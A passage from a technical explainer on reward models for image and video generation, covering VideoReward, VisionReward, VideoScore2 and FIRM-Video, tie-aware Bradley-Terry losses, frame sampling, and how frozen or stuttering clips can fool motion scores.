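$Q$ comes from the patches, $K$ and $V$ come from the words, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The product $QK^\top$ measures how relevant each word is to each patch, and the softmax turns these values into weights that add up to one. MPS builds the mask $M$ by comparing every word of the prompt with the dimension's word list, averaging the results and applying a threshold. Words above the threshold get 0, which leaves their relevance values unchanged, while words below it get $-\infty$, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. For the prompt "three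 red apples in soft light", the aesthetics mask would probably keep "red" and "light", and the alignment mask would keep "three".

The model computes the final score by multiplying the resulting vector by a summary vector of the whole prompt. Zhang and colleagues included the summary because a short prompt may have no words that pass the threshold. Through the summary, words that the mask removes can still affect the score, so the aesthetics score is not fully independent of the rest of the prompt.

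The team measured preference accuracy with and without each part, in per cent:

| Version | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore's architecture, trained on the MPS data | 70.7 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 57.5 |
| With cross-attention | 74.1 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 58.8 |
| With cross-attention and the mask | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Four separate models, one per dimension | 73.5 | 80.5 | 79.7 | 76.8 |

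Accuracy on detail is 26 points higher with the mask than without it. But the word list enters the network only through the mask, so without the mask the network has no input specifying which dimension to score and must give an image the same score on all four. The four separate models are a fairer comparison. MPS beats them by 8 points on detail, by 3 to 4 on aesthetics and alignment, and by less than 1 overall. Sharing one network across dimensions therefore seems to help, but by much less than 26 points.

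### Fitting ratings or fitting choices

Score regression is the simplest way to learn from ratings. The network outputs a number, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the human rating. If people rated a video 4 on visual quality and the model outputs 3.4, the loss is 0.36. VideoScore uses score regression for its five dimensions.

To train a model on choices across several dimensions, a team can apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each dimension separately. For the two videos of the woman with the cup, annotators would choose A on text alignment and B on motion quality. Training then raises A's text-alignment score and lowers its motion-quality score, both relative to B's. The model learns to reward A for showing all three actions without also rewarding the jerking arm, which it could not learn from a single overall label.

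A regression score of 4 is a 4 on the annotators' own scale, but a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero, and its spread can differ between dimensions. Liu and colleagues therefore normalise VideoReward's three scores on a validation set before averaging them.

The team trained Qwen2-VL-2B with both methods on increasingly large shares of the data. Both versions improved with more data, and the Bradley-Terry version performed better at every data size.

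### Bradley-Terry with ties

Plain Bradley-Terry has no outcome for a tie. MPS works around this with PickScore's target of one half for each tied image, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. VideoReward gives ties a probability of their own, using an extension that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + \theta e^{r_A}}$$

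$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B})(e^{r_B} + \theta e^{r_A})}$$

The number $\theta$ sets how readily the model predicts a tie. At $\theta = 1$ ties have zero probability and the formulas reduce to plain Bradley-Terry. Liu and colleagues use $\theta = 5$. (The VideoReward paper attaches $\theta$ to the wrong score in its line for "A wins", so its three probabilities don't add up to one. The formulas here do.)

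Suppose A scores 2 points more than B. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39, A wins with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 5), or 60%. B wins with probability 1 / (1 + 5 × 7.39), or about 3%, and the remaining 38% is the chance of a tie. The table gives rounded figures for other differences.

| A's score minus B's | A wins | Tie | B wins | A wins under plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 50% |
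| 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% | 73% |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 3% | 88% |
| 4 | 92% | 8% | under 1% | 98% |

A tie is the most likely outcome until the scores differ by about 1.5. For a pair that annotators called a tie, the loss is 0.41 if the scores are equal, 0.97 if they differ by 2 and 2.52 if they differ by 4, so training pulls the scores of tied videos together. It also pushes the scores of clear winners and losers further apart. To have a 60% chance of winning, A must score 2 points higher than B, compared with only 0.4 under plain Bradley-Terry.

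Liu and colleagues found that the plain model gave many tied validation pairs a sizeable difference in score. The version with ties kept the difference near zero for those pairs and still separated the pairs in which people preferred one video. A generator trained with the plain model could raise its reward through differences that people don't care about.

### Where VideoReward reads its scores

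A vision-language model processes its input as a sequence of tokens, small units of text or image. In most of these models, each token can draw on the tokens before it but not those after it. Many reward models compute all their scores from the last token, because it can draw on the video, the instructions and the prompt. A linear layer turns that token's vector into one number for each dimension.

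The vector mixes information from the video and the prompt, so the visual-quality score can change when the prompt changes, even if the video stays the same. A sharp clip of a dog might lose points for visual quality under the prompt "a sleeping cat", although the mismatch should affect only text alignment. Liu and colleagues call this context leakage.

VideoReward keeps the prompt from affecting the visual and motion quality scores by placing it after their tokens in the input. The input starts with the video, followed by a description of visual quality and a special token for that score, then a description of motion quality and its token. The prompt comes next, and the text-alignment token comes last.

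The other dimensions can still influence each other. The motion token comes after the visual-quality token and can draw on it, and the text-alignment token can draw on both. A beautiful video could therefore get too high a score for text alignment.

Hiding the prompt also means that VideoReward's visual-quality token can't account for intended grain if a user asks for a grainy 1920s newsreel. The labelling process in *FIRM-Video* instead shows the prompt to the model that judges picture quality, so that the model can distinguish an intended style from a defect.

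Liu and colleagues tested each design choice on VideoGen-RewardBench, a test set they built from newer videos. Each cell gives preference accuracy in per cent, first with ties and then without.

| Version | Overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 58.4 / 70.2 | 54.2 / 73.6 | 61.2 / 65.6 | 52.6 / 71.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 61.2 / 72.6 | 52.3 / 77.1 | 59.4 / 73.5 | 53.1 / 71.6 |
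| Bradley-Terry with ties | 61.5 / 73.4 | 60.5 / 76.3 | 64.6 / 72.4 | 53.6 / 72.1 |
| With ties and separate tokens | 61.3 / 73.6 | 59.7 / 75.7 | 66.0 / 74.7 | 53.8 / 72.2 |

Switching from ratings to choices brings the largest improvement in accuracy on decisive pairs, nearly 8 points for motion. When the test includes ties, modelling them adds 8 points for visual quality and 5 for motion, but only 0.3 points to overall accuracy. It also slightly lowers accuracy on decisive pairs for both visual quality and motion.

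The separate tokens help even less. They raise motion accuracy by about 2 points on decisive pairs, but overall accuracy rises by only 0.2 points when ties are excluded and falls by 0.2 when they are included. Accuracy on visual quality, one of the two scores that the new order was meant to protect, drops by 0.7 to 0.8 points. Differences this small could be due to chance. The new order also adds 2 points on decisive pairs in GenAI-Bench, where the team uses only the text-alignment score.

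The test may also detect leakage poorly. Both videos in a pair have the same prompt, so if the prompt raises or lowers both visual-quality scores equally, the ranking doesn't change. Leakage should do more harm when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to keep only the training clips above a certain visual quality, but the ablation does not measure this.

### VisionReward: learning to answer yes or no

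VisionReward's network outputs answers to the checklist questions, and a separate step turns those answers into scores. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language models, CogVLM2 for images and CogVLM2-Video for videos, to output "yes" or "no" for every question except the one VQAScore handles.

If 97% of images pass "Does the image avoid being completely blurry?", a network that always answers yes is right 97% of the time without using the image. Balancing the yes and no answers in the training data lowers that to half, so the network has to use the image to do better. The balanced set has about 2.4 questions per image, and the training run covers it roughly once.

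After balancing, half of the training images fail each question, although far fewer may fail in practice. The network will therefore probably predict failure too often.

To measure accuracy, Xu and colleagues built a test of 1,364 image questions and gave it to several models. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Composition | Quality | Fidelity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | 78.8 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 83.9 |
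| CogVLM2 before fine-tuning | 65.8 | 67.1 | 53.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | 62.7 | 61.9 | 70.1 |
| Gemini | 69.4 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 74.9 |

Fine-tuning helped most on fidelity, which covers details, bodies, faces and hands. GPT-4o and this version of Gemini date from 2024, and current general models would probably do better. The test merges neighbouring degrees of a quality, which makes it easier than the actual checklist.

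A separate test of 1,209 images used the checklist questions. The network was right 97% of the time about whether an image was completely blurry and 89% about whether it was blurry, but only 62% about whether it was clear and 64% about whether it was very clear. The first two figures are high partly because very blurry images are rare. The network is weakest at telling good images from ordinary ones, the distinction that matters most for recent generators.

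The network does worst at judging the quality of hands. It correctly identifies whether an image contains hands 93% of the time and is right 90% of the time on "Are the human hands perfect?", but its accuracy is only 26% on "Are the human hands essentially correct?" and 38% on whether they avoid obvious errors. Reversing every answer to the "essentially correct" question would raise its accuracy to 74%, so the network evidently responds to something in these images but draws the line between acceptable and faulty hands in a very different place from the annotators. Balanced training may have contributed to this. The effect on the final score is limited because the step that sets the weights gives both low-accuracy questions a weight of zero.

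An image that is very clear must also be clear. The training loss doesn't enforce this kind of consistency, but the network's answers about a single quality agree in about 98% to 99% of cases across the four image dimensions. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as with the hands.

VisionReward also discards the network's confidence. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 51% for one image and 99% for another, both get the same credit. VideoReward's continuous scores can express such differences.

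### VideoScore2: writing an analysis first

VideoScore2 writes a detailed analysis of the video and then gives three whole-number scores, each from 1 to 5. He et al. trained it in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

In the supervised stage, the model learns to reproduce the dataset's explanations and scores one token at a time. This teaches it the format and the kinds of faults to look for. But most explanations are 200 to 600 words long and the scores are only three digits, so most of the training signal comes from the explanations, and a wrong score is penalized little more than a wrong word.

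The second stage uses GRPO to correct this. The model writes eight responses for each video, and each response gets a reward that depends on how closely its scores match the human ones:

| Match with the three human scores | Reward |
|---|---|
| All three exact | 1.0 |
| Two exact, one off by one point | 0.7 |
| One exact, two off by one point | 0.4 |
| All three off by one point | 0.1 |
| Any score off by two or more points | 0 |

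If the human scores are 4, 3 and 2, a response of 5, 4 and 1 gets 0.1, even though none of its scores match exactly. A response of 4, 3 and 4 matches two scores but gets nothing because the third is off by two points. He and colleagues chose this rule because they consider a two-point error on a five-point scale a serious misjudgement.

The rule also favours cautious scores. Suppose the model has two scores right and, for the third, assigns a 50% probability to each of 2 and 4. Answering 2 earns a reward of 1.0 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. Answering 3 earns 0.7 every time, even though the model assigns 3 zero probability.

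GRPO raised exact accuracy on the team's own test from 39.8% to 44.5%. The best results came after about 300 steps, and further training reduced accuracy on that test.

Whole-number scores leave many pairs tied, so VideoScore2 converts them into fractions by multiplying the most likely score by the probability the model gave it. A 3 with 90% probability becomes 2.7. Taken literally, this formula can reverse an obvious ranking. If the model gives 55% to a score of 4 and 45% to a score of 5, the result is 2.2, which is lower than the 2.7 in the first example. A probability-weighted average would give 4.45. Even so, the fractions raised accuracy on pairs from one outside benchmark, T2VQA-DB, from 30.2% to 50.6%, presumably by breaking ties.

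He and colleagues also trained a supervised version without the analyses. The comparison, in per cent, is less favourable to written reasoning than the system's design suggests.

| Test | Task | With analysis | Without analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore2's own test | Match a rating | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | Match a rating | 66.9 | 59.1 |
| VideoPhy2 | Match a rating | 30.0 | 21.8 |
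| VideoGen-RewardBench | Choose between two videos | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| T2VQA-DB | Choose between two videos | 52.4 | 58.6 |

Having the model write an analysis first raises its score by about 8 points at matching human ratings, but lowers it by 4 to 6 points at picking the better of two videos. The team calls the loss slight and keeps the analyses because they give a better average result. But picking the better video matters more for training a generator, since both GRPO and preference pairs depend on comparing outputs for the same prompt.

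### FIRM-Video: checking before scoring

*FIRM-Video* criticises free-form analyses because they can miss brief actions and small details in the prompt, justify a score after the fact, and count one fault several times. For example, a distorted hand might lower the scores for following the prompt, physical plausibility and picture quality. To fix these problems, the paper proposes a set of checks whose answers determine the score.

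For instruction following, a language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions and gives each an importance $m_i$ from 1 to 5. A vision-language model then looks at the video frames and answers each question with a short note of the evidence. A requirement that it can't verify counts as unmet. With $z_i = 1$ for yes and 0 for no, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i m_i z_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

For the woman with the cup, suppose "Is there a woman?" and "Is there a cup?" each have importance 3, and the three actions each have importance 4. Video B, in which she never sets the cup down, scores 14 out of 18, or 0.78. A fixed rule converts this fraction into a rating from 1 to 5.

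World coherence covers physics, common sense and the stability of objects. One model lists the people, objects and actions in the video without access to the prompt. A language model then writes questions about possible faults in each, using the prompt only to avoid treating an intended fantasy as an error. Another model answers the questions, also without the prompt. Each item's score is the fraction of its questions that reveal no fault, and the final score is a weighted average across items. If two of four questions about the woman's arm movement reveal faults, that movement scores 0.5. Averaging within each item first keeps a crowded street scene from losing points just because it produces many more questions than a portrait.

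Picture quality gets a simpler treatment. A vision-language model receives a fixed list of common defects and directly writes an analysis and a rating.

Running all these steps for every video during generator training would take too much computation. The team therefore ran them once to create 88,044 training examples and fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter models on the results. At run time, the model takes the prompt and eight frames and produces an analysis and a score in one pass, without writing a checklist.

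Fine-tuning cut the average error of Qwen3-VL-8B from 1.33 to 0.78 points on the five-point scale, measured on the team's own test of 250 videos with human ratings. The full checklist process has an error of 0.73, so the fast model is nearly as accurate. Fine-tuning also improved how the model ranks videos, not only how generously it scores them. On world coherence, the correlation between its ranking and the human ranking rose from 0.29 to 0.53. But comparing the fine-tuned model with its base measures the effect of the whole training set, and some of the gain might have come from any good set of AI-written scores, even one made without checklists.

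### Do the written reasons explain the score?

A reason explains a score if changing the reason would change the score. VideoScore2 writes its analysis before its scores, so the analysis can influence them. The comparison with and without analyses confirms that learning to write them changes the scores. It doesn't show that a particular fault described in the analysis caused a particular deduction, because the model can still use the video when it produces the scores and may rely on that instead.

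VideoScore2's training does little to ensure that the model's explanations reflect the actual basis for its scores. In some of the training examples, a language model edited the explanation to fit scores that the team had already settled. GRPO then rewards only the three scores, so a response that describes a flicker that isn't in the video still gets the full reward if its scores are right.

*FIRM-Video* is better in this respect, at least in its training data. For instruction following and world coherence, the answers to the checklist determine the score, and a language model then puts those answers into prose, so the analysis gives the actual grounds for the score. For picture quality, one model produces the analysis and the score together, so the analysis may not give the actual grounds. The fine-tuned model also learns to imitate the finished analyses without carrying out the checks.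 It could write "the third action is missing" because such sentences often accompany a score of 3.

A direct test of whether the analysis affects the score would be to stop the model after its analysis, change "the third action is missing" to "all three actions are present", and let it continue to the score. If the score stays the same, that sentence had no effect on it. He and colleagues instead had people check whether VideoScore2's analyses were accurate and appropriate, which is useful, but an accurate analysis can still have no influence on the score.

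VisionReward has the clearest link between reasons and scores because its score is a weighted sum of the answers, so the effect of each answer is known. However, the network does not explain its answers, and its answers to some questions are often wrong. A developer can see how much a wrong judgement about hands contributed to the score, but not why the network made it.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

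All these models give one final score per dimension, even when people disagree. If four people rate one video 3, 3, 3 and 3 and another 2, 2, 4 and 4, both average 3, although the raters disagree about the second. *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a probability distribution over scores on several dimensions at once.

Their loss adds the usual squared error to the Wasserstein distance between the predicted distribution and the human one, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. For the second video, the human distribution would be half at 2 and half at 4. A prediction with everything at 3 is at a distance of 1, because all the probability has to move one point, while a half-and-half prediction is at a distance of 0. This kind of loss could teach a model to predict where people disagree.

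But Zhai and colleagues use a single point as the target, the video's final label. If that label is 3, a prediction entirely at 3 has a loss of 0 and the half-and-half prediction has a loss of 1. Training therefore penalises any spread in the predictions, and the model does best by predicting a single score, as ordinary regression does.

An earlier step removes most of the disagreement from the data, which come from *Video-Bench* and include four human ratings per video. The team treats a video's ratings as reliable if all four annotators agree, or if only one differs and by no more than a point. It trains a scoring model on the videos with reliable ratings, then replaces the ratings of all the others with that model's predictions. Ratings of 2, 2, 4 and 4, for example, would be replaced, so the reward model would never train on them. This can give a steadier training signal because some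 disagreement is carelessness, but it also removes genuine differences in taste. The team could have used the spread of the four ratings as the target instead.

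## Judging motion and consistency over time

A video's motion can be bad in several largely unrelated ways. The table separates six qualities that papers often group under "temporal quality" or "motion quality", and gives an example of a fault in each that could occur in the video of the woman with the cup. The last column shows how many of VisionReward's checklist questions cover each quality.

| Quality | Example of a fault | VisionReward's questions |
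|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Her arm jerks from one position to the next | 2, under stability |
| Stability of picture and camera | The picture flickers or the camera shakes | 10, under stability |
| Preservation of shape | The cup's handle melts into its side | 7, under preservation |
| Dynamic degree | She hardly moves | 8, under dynamic |
| Realism of movement | Her elbow bends the wrong way | 2, under fidelity |
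| Physical law | The cup hangs in the air after she lets go | 4, under physics |

These make up 33 of the 64 video questions. Not all of them require more than one frame, since three of the preservation questions are about the object's shape at the start of the video.

The checklist has eight questions about how dynamic a video is, four about objects and four about the camera, and each set runs from "not static" to "highly dynamic". A yes to one of these questions only means more movement, which may be wrong for the prompt, while a yes elsewhere in the checklist means a better video.

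The six qualities also conflict with each other. If somebody froze the cup video on its first frame, the arm would no longer jerk, the picture would not flicker, the cup would keep its shape and nothing would break a physical law. Only dynamic degree and text alignment would suffer, so a reward that gives those two little weight would favour the frozen clip.

### Which frames the reward model receives

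Reward models usually process only a sample of a video's frames, either a fixed number per video or frames taken at a fixed time interval.

| Clip length | Gap with 8 frames per clip | Frames at 2 per second | Frames at 4 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.25 s | 4 | 8 |
| 6 seconds | 0.75 s | 12 | 24 |
| 12 seconds | 1.5 s | 24 | 48 |

When a fixed number of frames is sampled from each clip, apparent speed depends on the clip's length. If the woman's hand moves at 20 centimetres a second, it moves 5 centimetres between sampled frames in the two-second clip and 30 centimetres in the twelve-second clip. The second set of frames looks far more abrupt, although the movement is the same. With a fixed interval between frames, equal speeds produce equal changes. Liu and colleagues, who sample two frames a second, found that a fixed interval significantly improved VideoReward's judgement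 of motion, especially for videos of varying length, though they give no figures.

In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared video generators using an AI judge that saw eight frames from each video. The judge ranked Sora 2's eight-second clips first and its twelve-second clips second, while people ranked them fifth and sixth and put Seedance 2.0 first. According to the team, the eight frames covered more events in longer clips, which the judge mistook for better reasoning, and the judge missed how smoothly Seedance's objects moved. Part of the error may simply reflect the judge's difficulty with close pairs. It was right on 89.1% of the pairs that people rated far apart but only 47.5% of the close ones, many of which compared Seedance with Sora.

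Sampling frames at a fixed interval still loses whatever happens between them. *PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of physical errors in generated videos, describes a clip in which a spoon stirring mustard and ketchup jumps to a new position between 1.50 and 1.62 seconds. At four frames a second, a reward model would receive the frames at 1.50 and 1.75 seconds, which would show the spoon in two places, just as they would if somebody were stirring normally. Sampling at two frames a second leaves half-second gaps, long enough to miss an entire jerk of an arm.

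Using more frames takes more computation and doesn't always improve a judge's accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested three frame rates for answering questions about videos. Accuracy was 34.9% at two frames a second, 37.2% at four and 37.6% at eight, so most of the gain came from the first doubling. These percentages are low partly because the generators often failed to produce the expected event. When choosing the better of two videos, the same type of judge agreed with people on 73.1% of decisive pairs with about ten frames per video and on 72.3% with four frames a second.

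VisionReward was trained on clips of at most six seconds, sampled at four frames a second, for a maximum of 24 frames. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Sora 2 makes twelve-second clips, which are twice as long. A developer could fit a twelve-second clip into 24 frames by sampling less often, but motion would then appear faster. Scoring each half separately would preserve the apparent speed but could miss a jacket that is blue in the first half and green in the second.

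### Image reward models on short and long clips

On clips of about two seconds, reward models that judge single frames do as well as those designed for video, but they fall well behind VisionReward on six-second clips. The figures, from Xu and colleagues, are preference accuracies in per cent, without ties.

| Reward model | Judges | GenAI-Bench (about 2 s) | MonetBench (6 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Images | 72.1 | 58.4 |
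| PickScore | Images | 75.4 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | Images | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| MPS | Images | 67.6 | 58.9 |
| VideoScore | Videos | 71.4 | 54.9 |
| VisionReward | Videos | 74.4 | 72.1 |

The team concludes that longer videos contain dynamic information that other reward models can't assess. This makes sense because little can change in two seconds, so a good frame is a fair guide to the whole clip. VideoScore's drop shows that a model needs more than video input. Most of VideoScore's training clips lasted two or three seconds.

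But the two tests differ in their video generators as well as in clip length. The MonetBench videos come from CogVideoX, VideoCrafter2 and Open-Sora, the same three generators that produced VisionReward's training videos and the preference pairs used to set its weights. VisionReward therefore had an advantage on MonetBench that the image models lacked. Liu and colleagues tested it on clips of four to six seconds from twelve newer generators, where it was 67.6% accurate. That is far above VideoScore's 50.2% on the same clips but 4.5 points below VisionReward's MonetBench result. A better test of length would compare the same six-second clips with versions cut to two seconds, using new human judgements for both.

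### How accurately VisionReward judges motion

Xu and colleagues tested the temporal dimensions directly by giving several models 1,308 questions about videos. As in their image test, they merged neighbouring degrees of each quality to make the answers less subjective. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Stability | Dynamic | Physics | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | 64.8 | 75.4 | 68.1 | 72.0 |
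| CogVLM2 before fine-tuning | 49.3 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 69.1 | 62.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemini | 58.1 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 59.6 |

The untuned model's accuracy is close to chance on everything except the amount of movement. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on preservation by 24 points, the largest gain. All four results are still below the 79% to 84% that VisionReward reached on questions about still images, and stability, which includes smoothness, is the weakest.

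A second test of 1,000 videos used the actual checklist. The network is far better at recognising gross failures than excellence. Its accuracy is 93.5% when judging whether an object's shape avoids becoming chaotic, but only 54.2% when judging whether the shape is perfectly maintained. For picture stability, its accuracy is 87.6% when judging whether a video avoids noticeable instability and 43.1% when judging whether it is very stable.

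Accuracy varies most across the physics questions, from 86.6% on whether the content belongs to the physical world to 77.4% on obvious violations and 36.6% on full compliance with physical law. For full compliance, as with hands, the network's threshold evidently differs from the annotators'. Full compliance is also hard to judge from sampled frames, because a yes requires ruling out a violation at every moment.

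The low accuracy does not directly harm VisionReward's score, which gives weight to only one physics question, whether the content is part of the physical world. Because the physics score is so narrow, it could penalize a flying dragon even if the prompt asked for one, and it might not penalize a cup that hangs in the air in an ordinary kitchen.

### Why the amount of movement is hard to reward

In VisionReward's data, the answers to all eight dynamic questions correlate slightly negatively with human preference (−0.009 to −0.079). By comparison, the correlation is 0.338 for completely realistic movement and 0.313 for very stable picture quality.

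People may still care about movement even though these correlations are close to zero. The right amount depends on the prompt, so an average over many prompts can hide strong preferences in both directions. More movement also gives a weak generator more chances to make visible mistakes. The three generators in this dataset made many such mistakes, and the correlation could well be positive for better ones.

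These data give no basis for rewarding movement, and VisionReward gives no weight to its questions about how much objects move. When Xu and colleagues used it to train the generator CogVideoX-2B, the stability score rose from 0.272 to 0.309 and the dynamic score fell from 0.047 to 0.036. That dynamic score gives weight only to questions about the camera, so it would not reflect a loss of object movement.

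Measures that compare neighbouring frames have a worse problem, because a frozen clip gets a perfect result. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, work with the classical assumption that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. They calculate how far a video departs from this assumption:

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I$$

$I$ is the brightness at a pixel, $\mathbf{u}$ is the velocity of the motion there, and $\nabla I$ is how quickly brightness changes across the picture. Suppose brightness rises by 10 with each pixel to the right and the pattern moves right by two pixels per frame. A fixed pixel then darkens by 20 per frame, so the first term is −20, the second is 2 × 10 = 20, and $\delta$ is zero. In a frozen clip both terms are zero, so $\delta$ is also zero. Ye and colleagues found that training a generator to minimise $\delta^2$ produced blurry,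 static videos.

They use $\delta$ as an input instead. One classifier learns to tell real videos from generated ones using maps of $\delta$, and another uses the paths of points tracked through the whole clip. The more a generated video resembles real footage in these respects, the higher its reward. Real footage moves, so a frozen clip should score badly. This approach needs no human labels, but it measures only resemblance to real movement, so the movement could still be wrong for the prompt.

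### A test with stuttering and frozen copies

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of how reward models respond to lost movement. In instruction-guided editing, a model changes an existing video according to an instruction. If the instruction is to change a walking man's coat, he should keep walking in the edited video.

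Li and colleagues took 120 edited videos from VE-Bench, made by eight editing models, and produced three altered copies of each. "Hold-2" keeps every second frame and shows it twice, "hold-4" keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the frozen copy repeats the first frame throughout. All three are as long as the original. The researchers call hold-2 mild motion suppression, but the fault is closer to stuttering than to slow motion, because a moving person still covers the same distance in the same time, only in coarser steps.

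The last column of the table shows how often each reward gave its highest score to one of the three copies instead of the original. A random scorer would choose a copy 75% of the time.

| Reward | Original | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen | A copy scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
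| VideoReward, text alignment | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |
| VideoScore | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |
| Similarity of neighbouring frames | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |

Li and colleagues read the 76% and 80% as a bias towards suppressed motion, but both are so close to 75% that a lack of preference explains them equally well. VideoReward's motion-quality score, by contrast, clearly favours the copies and is highest for the frozen one, even though the model's input includes instructions to give largely static videos a low motion score. Perhaps few of its training clips were completely still, and among the rest, those with less movement had fewer faults. The text-alignment score falls because a frozen clip no longer shows the action, and this drop nearly offsets the rise in motion quality in the overall score.

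The team also tested a composite reward that combines measures of appearance with measures of consistency over time. It chose a copy in 97% of cases, compared with 62% without the consistency measures.

Claude Opus 4.8, a general AI model, did better on the extreme case. Scoring a different set of edits from 1 to 7, it gave the frozen copy the lowest score every time, with an average of 3.71. But on average it scored the stuttering versions no lower than the originals, giving hold-2 5.38, hold-4 5.29 and the originals 5.29. A simple linear classifier using the internal features of the team's own base reward model showed the same pattern. It separated originals from frozen copies with 96.2% accuracy, but from either kind of stuttering version with only 52.9%, about the same as guessing. A more complex classifier might have found a difference.

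Frame sampling can make stuttering impossible to detect. If a model takes frames 0, 12, 24 and so on from a 24-frame-per-second clip, the hold-2 copy has the same pictures as the original at those positions. Sampling can't be the whole explanation for VideoReward, because its scores did change.

In a study with 25 raters and 500 votes, people preferred the original to hold-2 in 96% of votes and to hold-4 in 98%. They also rejected every clip whose movement came from an unrelated video. Across all three kinds of comparison, VideoReward's motion-quality score agreed with the human majority on 23% of pairs.

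### Motion collapse during optimisation

Training on a reward with this weakness can remove movement from a generator's videos. Li and colleagues, who call this motion collapse, produced it in two ways with the composite reward and the editing model UniVideo.

First, they kept the model fixed and adjusted the random noise from which it makes a single video. Forty steps matched the video's appearance to a reference edit, and another 80 raised the part of the reward that depends on time. Movement fell by 55%, while a measure of how well the video matched its text rose from 0.61 to 0.72. Someone monitoring only the reward and the text match would have seen steady progress and missed the loss of movement.

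Fine-tuning the editing model itself then reduced movement by 28% across all the clips and by 61% across those that had real movement at the start. The second group is very small. The new reward model described below kept more movement than the composite on every clip in that group, and the reported significance level of 0.016 corresponds to six clips.

The collapse does not always occur. On a second generator, CogVideoX-2b, the composite raised movement by 19%, while VideoScore cut it by 42% and a reward based on optical flow (an estimate of how each pixel moves) cut it by 88%. Picking the best of several normal outputs caused no comparable loss, presumably because a generator seldom produces a frozen clip by chance. The danger comes from methods that can gradually push a video towards stillness. LongCat-Video's developers also encountered static outputs from their video generator and combined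 several rewards to counter them.

### Adding frame differences to the input

To fix the weakness, Li and colleagues gave their reward model a second input alongside the source and edited videos:

$$\Delta_t = \tanh(x_{t+1} - x_t)$$

The model uses the difference in colour between each frame and the next, with a tanh function to limit the effect of very large changes. If nothing moves, the difference is zero. The model therefore no longer has to infer movement from features that barely reflect it.

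The team trained the model with Bradley-Terry to prefer original edits to the stuttering and frozen copies. That alone could teach it to reward any movement, so they added a second kind of losing video, in which every frame has a small random shift and rotation. A third part of the training loss, the anchor, keeps the scores for ordinary edits correlated with those of the earlier reward model. Removing each part in turn gave these results:

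| Version | Prefers original to hold-2 | Rejects random shaking | Correlation with human quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without the shaking examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

The complete model never rated a copy above the original on VE-Bench, and fine-tuning with it increased movement by only 1% for UniVideo and 9% for CogVideoX-2b.

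The model could have achieved its perfect score on hold-2 by detecting duplicate frames, without assessing movement at all, because a repeated frame gives a difference of exactly zero. A copy in five-times slow motion is a better test because it has blended frames and no plain repeats, and this kind of copy was not in the training data. The model scored the original higher in 95% of cases. On clips with movement borrowed from another video, its scores matched human preferences only 77% of the time, so it seems to detect missing movement more reliably than wrong movement.

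Motion is easier to judge in edited videos than in videos generated from text, because the source video shows how things should move. On VE-Bench, similarity to the source's movement correlated at 0.40 with human quality ratings, while the raw amount of movement correlated at −0.09. A text-to-video generator has no source clip, so the expected movement has to come from the prompt.

### Physics as a list of expected events

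*PhyRubric* bases its checks on each video's prompt, such as a request for a desk lamp that lights up when somebody turns its key switch. Language models draft the checks before anyone sees a video, and people revise them. Some checks test whether the video shows what the prompt describes. Others are about physics, and each of these states what should happen and which visible signs count as a violation.

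A physical check has three possible results: pass, fail and not shown. If nobody turns the key, the check on how the lamp responds is "not shown", and the missing action counts against text alignment instead. Each failure also has a severity, which limits the physics score:

| Severity | Example | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | An untouched object changes colour slightly | 4 |
| Major | The lamp lights but the desk beneath it stays dark | 3 |
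| Core | The central event happens in reverse | 2 |
| Fatal | An object vanishes or passes through another | 1 |

A video with no failures scores 5. Otherwise, the worst failure sets the maximum score, and each additional failure that is major or worse subtracts one point, down to a minimum of 1. A major failure limits the score to 3, so two major failures give 3 − 1 = 2. Two people who agree on the failures and their severity will give the same score, but they might not if they rated their overall impression of how plausible the video looks.

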